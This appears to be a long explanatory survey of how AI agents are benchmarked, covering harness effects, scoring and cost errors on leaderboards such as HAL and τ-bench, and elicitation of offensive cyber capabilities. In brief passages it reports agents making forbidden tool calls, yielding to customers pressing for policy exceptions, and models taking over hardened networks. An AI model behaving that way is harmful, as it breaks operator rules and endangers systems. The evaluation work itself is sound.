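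Testing a model in its native harness measures what buyers of the developer's product will get. It also avoids the complaint that the evaluator handicapped the model with unfamiliar tools. But the score doesn't separate the model's contribution from the harness's, and the product may soon change. Popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, according to a study that Liu and Han cite. In the same study, 35 successive releases of one harness brought no significant gain with a fixed model and nearly doubled its token use.

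A model doesn't always score highest in its native harness. On the general tasks of Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.1 in OpenClaw and 69.8 in OpenAI's own Codex. For the three GPT-5.6 models, Codex ranked fifth or sixth of the seven harnesses. On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Most of these gaps could be chance, so they don't show that the native harnesses are worse, but a native score still can't be treated as an upper limit on what a model can do. Someone who needs that limit should try several harnesses, particularly for hacking tasks, where the gap can be much larger.

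Comparing models in a common harness therefore shows which model is better under stated conditions, while comparing them in their native harnesses shows which product is better. Either comparison works only if one group runs all the agents on the same version of the tasks with the same limits. Companies' launch announcements often don't meet this condition. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) examines the tables that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic published in a single week of September. Many of the scores for competitors' models came from the competitors' own announcements or from public leaderboards. On AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's, a larger gap than most of the differences the tables were meant to show.

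### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking gives the order of the agents but not the size of the differences in real work. The ratio between two scores depends on which tasks were selected as well as on the models. On Harbor-Index, GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 23 tasks and MiMo V2.5 Pro passed 2, but Shi and colleagues had selected tasks that strong models usually failed. On an easier set, the same two models might score 95% and 85%.

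Pass rates also count all failures equally. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or leaks the user's credit card details. Partial credit, on the other hand, can give high scores to work that is mostly right but unusable. About half of the attempts on Harness-Bench earned at least 80% of the marks, but only a quarter earned full marks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Code had the highest average score, while OpenClaw fully completed more tasks and cost less. Which harness ranks first therefore depends on whether the user can accept unfinished work.

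Whether a ranking will hold on other tasks depends on how similar those tasks are to the original ones. Across Harbor's 54 benchmarks, agents that did well on one usually did well on others, and one general factor accounted for 67% of the variation in scores. Shi and colleagues looked for the smallest useful set by repeatedly adding the benchmark least related to those already chosen. Once the set had 12 benchmarks, every remaining benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one in the set.

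A group with a small budget can therefore learn the broad order of the agents from about a dozen well-chosen benchmarks. The exact order is less certain, since two rankings with a correlation of 0.7 typically disagree on about a quarter of all pairs of agents. Shi and colleagues also found that three tasks from each benchmark nearly reproduced its full ranking, with an average correlation of 0.92. But they picked those tasks after seeing all the results, and their agents ranged from very weak to very strong. Separating two agents of similar ability takes far more tasks.

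Scores on some benchmarks could not be predicted well. The researchers hid half of the scores and estimated them from the rest, with a typical error of 6.3 points. The error was 0.4 points for a benchmark of simple program repairs but 20.2 for FinanceAgent, which tests financial research. Difficulty did not explain the difference, because the 12 selected benchmarks included both easy and hard ones. A bank that chose an agent by its coding scores would therefore know little about how well it does financial work.

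The ranking of harnesses can also change with the kind of task. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Nanobot had the lowest average score of the seven harnesses on general tasks and the highest on tasks with images and other non-text material. There were only 26 tasks of the second kind, each attempted once, so Nanobot's first place could be luck. The gap for Kimi-K3 is harder to attribute to luck. On the same 26 tasks, it scored 72.7 in OpenClaw and 28.1 in Codex, although its scores in the two harnesses were only about two points apart on general tasks.

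## Checking the scores a leaderboard publishes

HAL's developers also compared a general-purpose harness with Tool-Calling, a harness written for τ-bench, on that benchmark's airline tasks, in which an agent changes reservations for a simulated customer. On the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the general harness scored 13 points lower across nine models. This gap is not reliable evidence that general harnesses perform worse, because Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that the grader had never run on about half of the general harness's attempts and that HAL had stored those attempts as failures.

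### Why these errors look like results

A static benchmark usually compares an answer with a reference in a single function. An interactive one also needs code to determine when an attempt has ended and call the grader, to log the model's calls and add up their price, and to replay actions to work out the correct final state. This code is part of the measurement, because a mistake in it changes the published number even if the tasks, the grading rule and the agent are sound.

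Such mistakes rarely produce an error message. If the grader doesn't run, the attempt gets a zero, which looks like any other failure. If the software counts a call twice, the total cost still looks plausible. Mistakes can also raise scores. *Position* (2026), an account of building an evaluation framework, describes a mismatch between two programs that made the framework record every failed script as a success.

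Liu found four errors of this kind by recomputing results from the public archives of HAL and τ²-bench, τ-bench's successor, without running any agent. Each error came from a sensible decision, such as adding up every logged call to avoid missing one. The errors arose when developers combined components that different people had written at different times, so reviewing any single component would probably not have revealed a problem.

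### From a closing message to a stored zero

Suppose a customer asks the general-purpose agent to move a flight to Tuesday.

1. The agent finds the reservation and changes it in the database. The customer now has the right flight.
2. The agent's own loop finishes. The harness sends one closing message, such as "Your flight is now on Tuesday", and exits.
3. τ-bench computes a reward only when the conversation formally ends. That happens if the agent calls a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human, or if the simulated customer replies with a stop marker.
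4. The customer, played by a language model, wasn't expecting the message and usually doesn't reply with the marker. The harness has already exited, so there is no further turn.
5. The conversation never formally ends, and the grader never compares the database with the correct final state. HAL stores a reward of 0.

The grader ran on 98% of attempts with Tool-Calling and 51% with the general harness. The ungraded attempts had a median of nine actions, far below any step limit, so the agents had not run out of steps.

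Liu then replayed each agent's actions in a fresh copy of the environment and scored the results by τ-bench's own rule. The general harness's score rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the 13-point gap. Dropping the ungraded attempts would have overstated the score at about 59% (0.30/0.51), because the graded attempts succeeded more often than the others.

Most of the improvement came from tasks that only require reading the database, which τ-bench's grader passes even if the agent does nothing. On tasks that require changing the database, the score rose only from 28% to 33%. Each of the 23 newly passed attempts on those tasks included the required change, so HAL had recorded completed work as failure. The tie is a fair comparison because the lenient rule applies to both harnesses, but much of the 43% score may not reflect useful work.

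The correction varied widely between models. These are the pass rates for five of the nine, in percent:

| Model | Tool-Calling | General harness, as published | General harness, all attempts graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49 | 52 | 60 |
| o3 | 49 | 20 | 38 |
| o4-mini | 41 | 18 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38 | 17 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 | 20 | 32 |

After regrading, the general harness still trails for seven of the nine models, down from eight. Each of its figures is based on only 40 to 82 attempts, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance. The harnesses also differ in ways that regrading can't remove. For example, Tool-Calling puts the airline's policy in the prompt, while the general agent has to open a file to read it.

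Liu's own code also needed a correction. The first count, published in September, missed 73 graded attempts, and Liu posted new figures in November. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) presents a separate framework for auditing HAL, which includes a check of the scorer that the auditors use to reproduce results.

### Costs counted twice

HAL's software logs each operation as a "span". When a harness calls a model through a wrapper library, and the wrapper calls the model company's own software, the log contains one span inside another, both with the same reply and token count. HAL added up all the spans, so it counted these calls twice. Hugging Face's *Trackio documentation*, written for a different logging tool, warns about this mistake.

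Of the 134 runs with logs, 70 had exactly double the correct token count and 46 had the correct one. Overall, HAL's reported costs were 36.5% too high. The doubling depended on the harness and the model's provider, so it distorted cost comparisons between agents.

HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page listed the cost of Claude Opus 4.1 in Tool-Calling as $69.78 without high reasoning and $149.98 with it. Liu found that the second figure should be half that, $74.99. Readers can't tell from the page whether HAL doubled the first figure too. If it did, high reasoning raised the cost by 115%. If the first figure is correct, the increase was 7%.

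Uneven doubling can also change which agents are on the Pareto frontier. Suppose one agent solves 40% of tasks at $3 per task and another solves 35% at $2. Both may be worth considering, but if the leaderboard lists the second at $4, it appears to solve fewer tasks for more money.

Liu did not recompute the costs behind HAL's ninefold price gap on Online Mind2Web. Even if the larger figure is twice the true cost and the smaller one is correct, the more expensive agent still cost more than four times as much.

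### Actions the agent never took

To find the correct final state of the database, τ-bench's grader resets the data and carries out the reference solution. It does this with the same function the agent uses, which adds every action to one list. HAL then stored that list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record contained the complete reference solution.

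When a general-purpose agent hands the customer to a human, the grader runs immediately and the harness adds its closing message afterwards. The grader's actions are therefore in the middle of the record, and removing the last few actions is not enough. Liu identified the grader's actions by comparing each record with the tool calls in the model's raw output. On tasks with at least two reference actions, replaying the stored actions gave the recorded reward for 70% of records, and for 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions.

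A researcher who counts actions in these records would therefore credit agents with work they didn't do, and a developer who trains on the records may be training on reference solutions.

### Regrading can introduce new errors

Like Terminal-Bench, τ²-bench lets users regrade saved results. Liu tested its regrading command on public trajectories with four versions of the software.

The developers had fixed the grader for the banking tasks and warned users that old and new scores were not comparable. No attempt in Liu's paired comparison went from a pass to a fail, but the fix still moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth among 17 submissions. A leaderboard that mixes grader versions can therefore rank agents wrongly even when each version improves on the last.

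An update changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The changelog listed these fixes but had no warning about comparing scores from before and after the update. Regrading changed 77 of 800 results, some from pass to fail and some from fail to pass. One model's score fell by 7 points, another's rose by 2.5, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

The largest error was in the telecom tasks, where the customer also has tools. τ²-bench has a "solo" mode in which the agent operates these tools itself. The regrading command identified this mode by a single agent name, but four files used a slightly different one. The command therefore built an environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to them failed. A recent update had made the command print a warning for each failed call and continue, so that older files could still be graded.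 The command therefore finished normally and printed scores 59 to 82 points too low. Regrading a file with the expected agent name gave its original score, which confirms the cause.

### The response and what remains uncertain

Liu reported the three HAL errors on September 3, 2026. HAL's maintainers reproduced all three on their own archive, added notes dated October 5 to the leaderboard, and replied on October 7. The notes state that some costs are too high by varying amounts, and that the general harness's airline scores are lower bounds and can't be compared directly with Tool-Calling's. In the notes, the maintainers also tell users to remove the reference actions from the trajectories.

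The numbers themselves had not changed by November 3. People who had already downloaded the archive or copied a score into a paper would not see the notes. Kapoor and colleagues announce on HAL's front page that they have stopped adding new models, and the page still displayed costs in November. The developers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom error was still waiting for approval.

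Liu examined only two leaderboards but expects similar errors elsewhere because the conditions that caused these are common. For example, every interactive benchmark has to decide when an attempt has ended, and each new harness may end attempts differently. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many leaderboards are affected. Liu could check these two only because they publish their records, which many others do not.

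Other audits provide some independent evidence. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) tested the 25 tools that change data in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents through hidden instructions, and found that at least five did not work as described. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) also found faults in static cybersecurity benchmarks, with 34 of 120 possible combinations of benchmark and fault present.

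### What benchmark papers disclose

Two published scores can also disagree because the groups ran different evaluations without saying so. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) report finding two SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. After spending an afternoon on both reports and the benchmark's code, they still could not tell which score to cite.

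They then audited the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four static ones. For each of five subjects, a paper earned 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none:

| Subject | Agent benchmarks, mean | Static benchmarks, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
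| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Reasons for failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers fully identified its container. Several gave a tag, which is a name the owner can later attach to different contents. A digest would have identified the exact container because it is computed from the contents.

The overall gap is less certain than the two averages suggest. One auditor scored all the papers in a single pass and read only the abstract and code repository for two of them. MBPP received full marks for cost because it reports the computing used in training, but SWE-bench received none even though it reports training time. Scoring MBPP as strictly would lower the static mean to 0.59. By Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own scores, leaving out the extra harness category would lower the agent mean slightly, to 0.36, although they suggest that the category pulls the mean down.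 The finding that agent papers omit inference costs and container digests is more certain, because it doesn't depend on fine distinctions.

Full disclosure lets readers decide whether two scores are comparable. Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmarks for Inspect, lists GPT-5's airline score on τ²-bench as 58.0% in its own version and 62.5% on the official leaderboard, and notes that the two used different message limits and numbers of attempts. The standard error is 7.1 points, so the scores don't conflict. For the banking tasks, Inspect Evals warns users not to compare its results directly with the official ones, because the agents have different search tools. Disclosure would not make a score correct, however, and many of the costs HAL published were wrong.

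### Keeping the records behind a score

Liu could correct HAL's airline scores without running the agents again because the records still existed. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, propose that evaluators publish such records in a standard form. A rollout is one attempt, and a rollout card contains:

- the task, the agent's actions, the environment's responses, the files produced, the timing, and any failures
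- every rule used to turn the records into a score, with its version
- a "drops manifest" for each rule, which lists the data it ignored and the attempts it excluded
- any information withheld from the public, with the reason

An audit of 50 widely used code repositories for training and evaluation found none that reported failed or skipped attempts next to the main score. The most common practice was to drop failures without showing how many there were.

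In one re-scoring of saved results under different rules, the largest difference was 20.9 points. It occurred on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, where agents beat the median human entry in 34.2% of cases but won a gold medal in only 13.3%. Few readers would confuse these two results if the leaderboard stated the rule. The effect is subtler on SWE-bench Verified, where two harnesses ran the same model. One submitted no patch on 50 of 500 tasks, and the other on only 4. The gap between the harnesses' scores is 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures and 13.3 if they are excluded. On τ-bench, changing the grader's rule reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

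Researchers can also use saved records to study questions that the original evaluation did not address. Masters and colleagues took 4,855 responses that a safety benchmark had labelled safe based on their text. In 1,002 of them, the agent had also made a forbidden tool call. The released data contained both labels, but the published text scores did not include this comparison.

A rollout card cannot correct errors in the underlying record. If HAL had published its trajectories as rollout cards, they would still have contained the grader's actions unless HAL had also recorded who took each action.

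### Reading the logs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should examine what agents did as well as whether they passed. They recommend choosing a specific question, making sure the log contains everything needed to answer it, and writing a rubric for labelling the behavior. People should then check a sample of the labels, preferably on logs that weren't used to write the rubric. The evaluator should compare how often the behavior occurs in successful and failed attempts only after this check. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also starts with the purpose of the analysis, which may just be to check that the evaluation worked.

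Kirgis and colleagues applied their method to 13 models on τ-bench's airline tasks and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. After they removed those 25, the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that the models solved the removed tasks in all five attempts only 1.6% of the time, and removing half of a benchmark's tasks nearly doubles the average score when models almost never solve that half. Kirgis and colleagues present the increase as ability that the benchmark had hidden. The models might do well on repaired versions of the removed tasks, but the study did not test this.

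GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equally reliable by the all-five measure, but the logs showed a difference that would matter to an airline choosing between them. On 13 tasks in which the customer pressed for an exception to the airline's policy, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

A model that reads logs can make mistakes too, and checking its work takes time and money that could go toward more attempts. Kirgis and colleagues argue in response that recognizing one behavior in a finished log is much easier than completing the task. That seems right for a clearly defined behavior, if people check the labels.

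HAL's experience suggests that reading logs is useful but insufficient. Its developers found by reading logs that a third airline harness had test tasks among its worked examples, and they withdrew its results in December 2025. They also removed duplicate model calls from the logs before analysing them, but the cost column still included the duplicates, and finding that error required recomputing the costs.

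### A procedure for publishing a score

The steps below combine Liu's proposals with those of the other audits and a few simple additional tests.

1. Test every new harness with a scripted agent that carries out the reference solution and then finishes in the way the harness normally does. Running the reference solution alone may not reveal a harness that exits before grading.
2. Publish the graded share next to the pass rate. A row that read "30% passed, 51% graded" would have warned HAL's readers.
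3. Count each model call once, either by adding up only the outermost spans or by keeping one entry for each response. Publish the ratio between the total for all spans and the total for the outermost ones, since a ratio of exactly 2 almost certainly means double counting. Check at least one run against the model provider's bill.
4. Label each logged action as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's. Let the grader replay the reference solution in a separate copy of the environment.
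5. State the exact versions of the grader and task data, and identify the container by its digest. Moghadasi and Ghaderi supply a template for this information, and software can fill most of it in automatically after each run.
6. Before regrading, run the old grader on the saved results and confirm that it reproduces the published scores. Then run the new grader and publish a before-and-after table with the result for each task. Make the command stop if too many replayed tool calls return something different from the original run.
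7. Keep scores from incompatible grader versions in separate tables. τ²-bench has done this since version 2.0.0.
8. Read the logs of tasks that nearly every agent fails, and of tasks on which stronger agents do worse than weaker ones. Kirgis and colleagues used both signs to find faulty tasks.
9. Publish the records, with a list of known errors inside the archive so that it travels with every copy. HAL encrypts its archive to keep the tasks out of automatically collected training data, and provides a script that lets anyone decrypt it.
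10. Ask someone outside the project to recompute a few scores from those records. Liu's audit of two leaderboards took a few days and required no model calls.

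## Testing for dangerous capabilities

Evaluators need to test models under equal conditions to rank them, but before claiming that a model cannot do something dangerous, they need to make the strongest practical attempt to get it to succeed. They call this elicitation. It involves improving the model's prompts and tools, giving it enough time and repeated attempts, and usually using a version that won't refuse the task.

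One genuine success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure is evidence only about the set-up in which it happened, and even there a few failures prove little. An agent that fails 12 times out of 12 could still have a success rate as high as 22% per attempt (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

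### Four scores on InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking exercises that run on InterCode, shows how much elicitation can matter. In a "capture the flag" (CTF) exercise, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, usually by exploiting a weakness in a small system. The exercises come from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, compare their own result at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, with three earlier ones:

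| Group | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF's authors, 2023 | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Google DeepMind, March 2024 | 24 of 81 | 30% |
| EnIGMA, a hacking harness, September 2024 | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| Palisade, December 2024 | 81 of 85 | 95% |

The groups tested different models. The InterCode-CTF paper used GPT-4 and DeepMind used Gemini 1.0, while Palisade used GPT-4o to act and another OpenAI model, o1-preview, to plan. DeepMind's low score is therefore weak evidence of poor elicitation, since Gemini 1.0 may have been a weaker model.

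The groups also counted different tasks. Palisade left out 15: twelve that relied on unavailable internet resources, two that required vision, and one whose answer was outdated. According to Turtayev and colleagues, DeepMind left out the same 15 and seven more. That would leave 78 tasks rather than 81, so one of the counts must be wrong. EnIGMA's 72 successes could all be among Palisade's 85 tasks. If so, the gap between the two would be nine tasks, or about 11 points instead of 23.

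Leaving out tasks also changed what the benchmark covered. Only one of the four tasks in binary exploitation (attacks on compiled programs) remained. Palisade's agent solved it, and Turtayev and colleagues list the whole category as saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to measure further progress.

Palisade counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. This @5 rule suits hacking better than most work, because a correct flag is easy to recognize and an attacker can often try again. On a live network, though, each failed attempt might alert a defender.

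### How much the set-up added

To isolate the effect of the set-up, it is better to compare GPT-4o with itself on the same 85 tasks:

| Set-up | Attempts per task | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 1 | 26 |
| Default | 10 | 43 |
| Improved, with GPT-4o also doing the planning | 5 | 79 |

In the default setup, the agent had ten turns and saw only its last five commands, with each output cut to 500 characters. The improved version allowed 30 turns and kept the full history, with up to 3,500 characters of each output. It also had more software installed and a reply format that the harness could parse reliably. The model wrote a thought before each action, as in ReAct, and made a plan partway through.

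Repeated attempts alone would not have revealed most of this ability. If GPT-4o's chance of success had been 31% on every task, ten attempts at each would have solved about 83 of the 85. In fact they solved 43, so the default set-up probably gave the model almost no chance on many of the others. Repetition helps when an agent sometimes succeeds, but it can't restore output that the harness always cuts off.

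The improved agent also had more turns per task, 150 in total compared with 100 across ten default attempts. The extra turns explain little of the gain, because a version with ten turns per attempt, or 50 in total, still solved 77 tasks, although it used o1-preview as its planner.

The default set-up would also have misled anyone tracking progress. With one attempt per task, GPT-4 solved 40 tasks and the newer GPT-4o solved 26, so the newer model appeared to be worse at hacking.

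Turtayev and colleagues then changed one part of their best agent at a time:

| Change | Solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o plans instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No extra software | 78 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| InterCode's original way of reading commands | 73 |
| GPT-4o mini acts instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

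No single change comes close to explaining the gap between 26 and 79, partly because an agent can compensate for one missing part with the others. The @5 rule also makes losses harder to see, since it counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If a change lowers the chance of solving a task from 80% to 60% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five falls only from nearly 100% to 99%. Looking at single attempts as well would give a clearer picture of which parts of a harness matter.

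GPT-4o mini, a smaller and weaker model, solved 71 InterCode-CTF tasks in the strong set-up, while GPT-4o solved 43 in the default one with twice as many attempts. Poor elicitation can therefore understate a model's ability by more than the difference between two models. Turtayev and colleagues cite a similar result from Project Naptime, in which Google's security researchers raised scores on two parts of a Meta benchmark from 5% to 100% and from 24% to 76% by changing only the agent's design.

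### The contamination check

Turtayev and colleagues suspected that some of the success came from memory. An agent based on an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sometimes submitted flags from unrelated exercises when it was stuck. To test this, they asked the agent to submit flags without solving the exercises and gave it 12 turns for each. It got nine right, seven of them within two turns. They took this as a sign that those seven were easy.

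Even if the agent had memorized all nine flags, counting those tasks as failures would still leave 72 of 85 tasks solved, or 85%. But the check detects only memorized flags. A model might still remember which weakness an exercise contains, which would make the exercise much easier. In one exercise, the agent used a web address that belonged to another exercise and found that exercise's flag. Turtayev and colleagues concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark, and that this might explain why GPT models started from higher scores than Gemini.

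The comparison of GPT-4o with itself is more reliable because the training data were the same in both set-ups. Memorization could still affect it, since better prompts and more attempts can also help a model recall what it has memorized.

### Why harness effects look smaller today

GPT-4o solved 53 more tasks with a better set-up, yet Liu and Han found that switching between modern harnesses changed about as many results as rerunning the same one. The two findings are compatible because GPT-4o's gain was over InterCode's default harness, which discarded most of what the agent had seen, while even mini-SWE-agent, the simplest harness that Liu and Han tested, keeps the whole history. Once Palisade had a good harness, most changes to it also made little difference.

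Models also now need less supporting software. *Cochise* (2026) describes a minimal harness tested on a network like that of a badly maintained small company. With each of two frontier models, the agent took over the whole network in three of five runs. The developers attribute this ability to the models rather than to the harness.

Elicitation still matters for weaker models. In *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks*, Nordio and Lotto (2026) tested two small models that fit in 6 GB of memory on a modified InterCode-CTF. The better model solved 25% of the tasks in one attempt and 41% in five. With a harness that split each problem into separate attempts and summarized the results, it solved 39% and used about a third fewer tokens than five plain attempts. For the other model, the harness did no better than two plain attempts.

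A model approaching a danger threshold is in a similar position, because it succeeds at the relevant tasks only some of the time. Small average differences between harnesses are therefore a poor reason to skip elicitation in a safety test.

### How quickly the replacements saturated

InterCode-CTF lasted about 16 months as a benchmark, from August 2023 to December 2024. Its best-known successor, Cybench, has 40 professional-level exercises from past competitions, the hardest of which took expert teams nearly 25 hours, according to AI World. Scores on Cybench rose from about 17% to 100%. *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives single-attempt scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, on the 35 exercises that Anthropic could run. AI World instead describes Opus 4.6's result as an @30 score, which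 would be a much weaker achievement. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative about frontier models.

Newer benchmarks use weaknesses in real software instead of exercises. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) collects the best scores reported by the middle of 2026:

| Benchmark | Best score |
|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 93% |
| CyberGym | 83.6% |
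| ExploitBench | about 70% |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours per task | 25% |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours per task | 35% |

By September 1, OpenAI's Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. Models had the most room to improve on ExploitGym, but their scores depended heavily on the time limit. GPT-5.6 Sol scored ten points higher with six hours than with two.

A benchmark can also stop being useful before any model reaches 100%. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, argues that this has happened to CyberGym's main test, partly because some of the remaining failures do not reflect a lack of ability. Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro had the same effect. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index on evaluations "intended to be challenging for years" that models saturated in months.

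Evaluators can still learn something from a saturated benchmark by looking at how models solve its tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this idea on several benchmarks, including InterCode and Cybench. A model judge compared pairs of successful trajectories, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how new models would do on harder tasks. The prediction error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that each new model matched the previous half-year's average, though that baseline is easy to beat.

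The method is risky as a safety test. It failed when abilities jumped, because judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models. For cybersecurity tasks, the error nearly quadrupled when the judge could not read the models' reasoning, which many companies do not release in full.

### What evaluators rely on in late 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. A model reaches the highest cybersecurity threshold, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

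In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The burden of proof should fall on showing that a model is below the level, because weak evidence of safety then leads to more caution. OpenAI soon concluded that Astra had reached the level, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was part of that evidence, but OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a private version from 20 more recently disclosed, serious flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws during the test. Experts also directed Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, where it discovered new flaws and built working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and restricted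 access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

The public benchmark had a minor role in this decision. Astra's perfect score showed that it was strong, but not how much stronger than the threshold required. The benchmark also tested known flaws, while the threshold concerns unknown ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates evaluations that inform the Critical rating from "additional informational assessments", which helps readers see which results mattered.

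Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says the company's coding model solved 25% of the exercises in Cybench, a standard benchmark, with ten attempts at each. Comparable models solved 17 to 27%. This supports the claim that the model adds little to what people can already get. That comparison requires testing the models under the same conditions, but a mediocre harness can be enough. The report also treats the low scores as evidence of the limits of frontier models. That conclusion would need much stronger elicitation, and Anthropic's models were already solving almost all of the exercises.

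AISI now relies heavily on cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks that an agent has to attack in many steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network with a deliberately planted route for attackers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on its hardest range so far, which has stronger defenses and no planted route. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

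| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

AISI had spent five months on Zero Energy, and two models solved it the first time anyone used it. Pass rates don't distinguish the two models, but the newer one took little more than a third of the time the older one did.

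AISI had turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes other limits. A configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, so they started like an attacker who already had a foothold. The network had no security team watching it, no cloud systems and no real users. The result is strong evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from a foothold, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside or avoid detection. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

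It also describes the results as a lower bound on GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, accepting that the model might have succeeded at the tasks it failed if given more time, more tokens or different prompts.

METR has also had to move beyond its original tests. It estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, covers public models. It adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. In one task, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs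 useful.

Some questions can't be answered from outside a company. METR had access to internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers can't check the reasoning as they could check a public benchmark.

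### Standard suites or tests built for one threat

Standard suites are best for following trends. Evaluators can run old and new models on the same tasks and see how fast scores rise, until the tasks become too easy. Building a range takes months, so sharing one also saves a lot of work.

Shared environments also let outsiders check claims. When Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a large leap in hacking ability, skeptics answered that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of public benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects the public evidence on that dispute. Governments benefit too. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes compare a Chinese open-weight model with others on ExploitBench. But the benefit depends on developers taking part. The survey of Indian models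 found mid-2026 scores on the four newer cybersecurity benchmarks for only two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

A test built for one model or one threat can be harder than any public suite, and its answers can stay secret. It can also match the wording of a threshold. For example, Astra's tests on a hardened browser bear directly on OpenAI's definition of Critical, whereas school-level exercises could not. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders, which few standard suites include.

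Custom tests can also reveal problems that a capability benchmark would not. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested several versions of the same model with different safeguards for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused a set of dangerous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them.

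The main drawback is that the results are hard to compare or repeat. AISI has run only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy and can't say exactly how much harder the range is than The Last Ones. If every developer builds its own secret test, the public has to take each company's word that its threshold is as strict as the others'.

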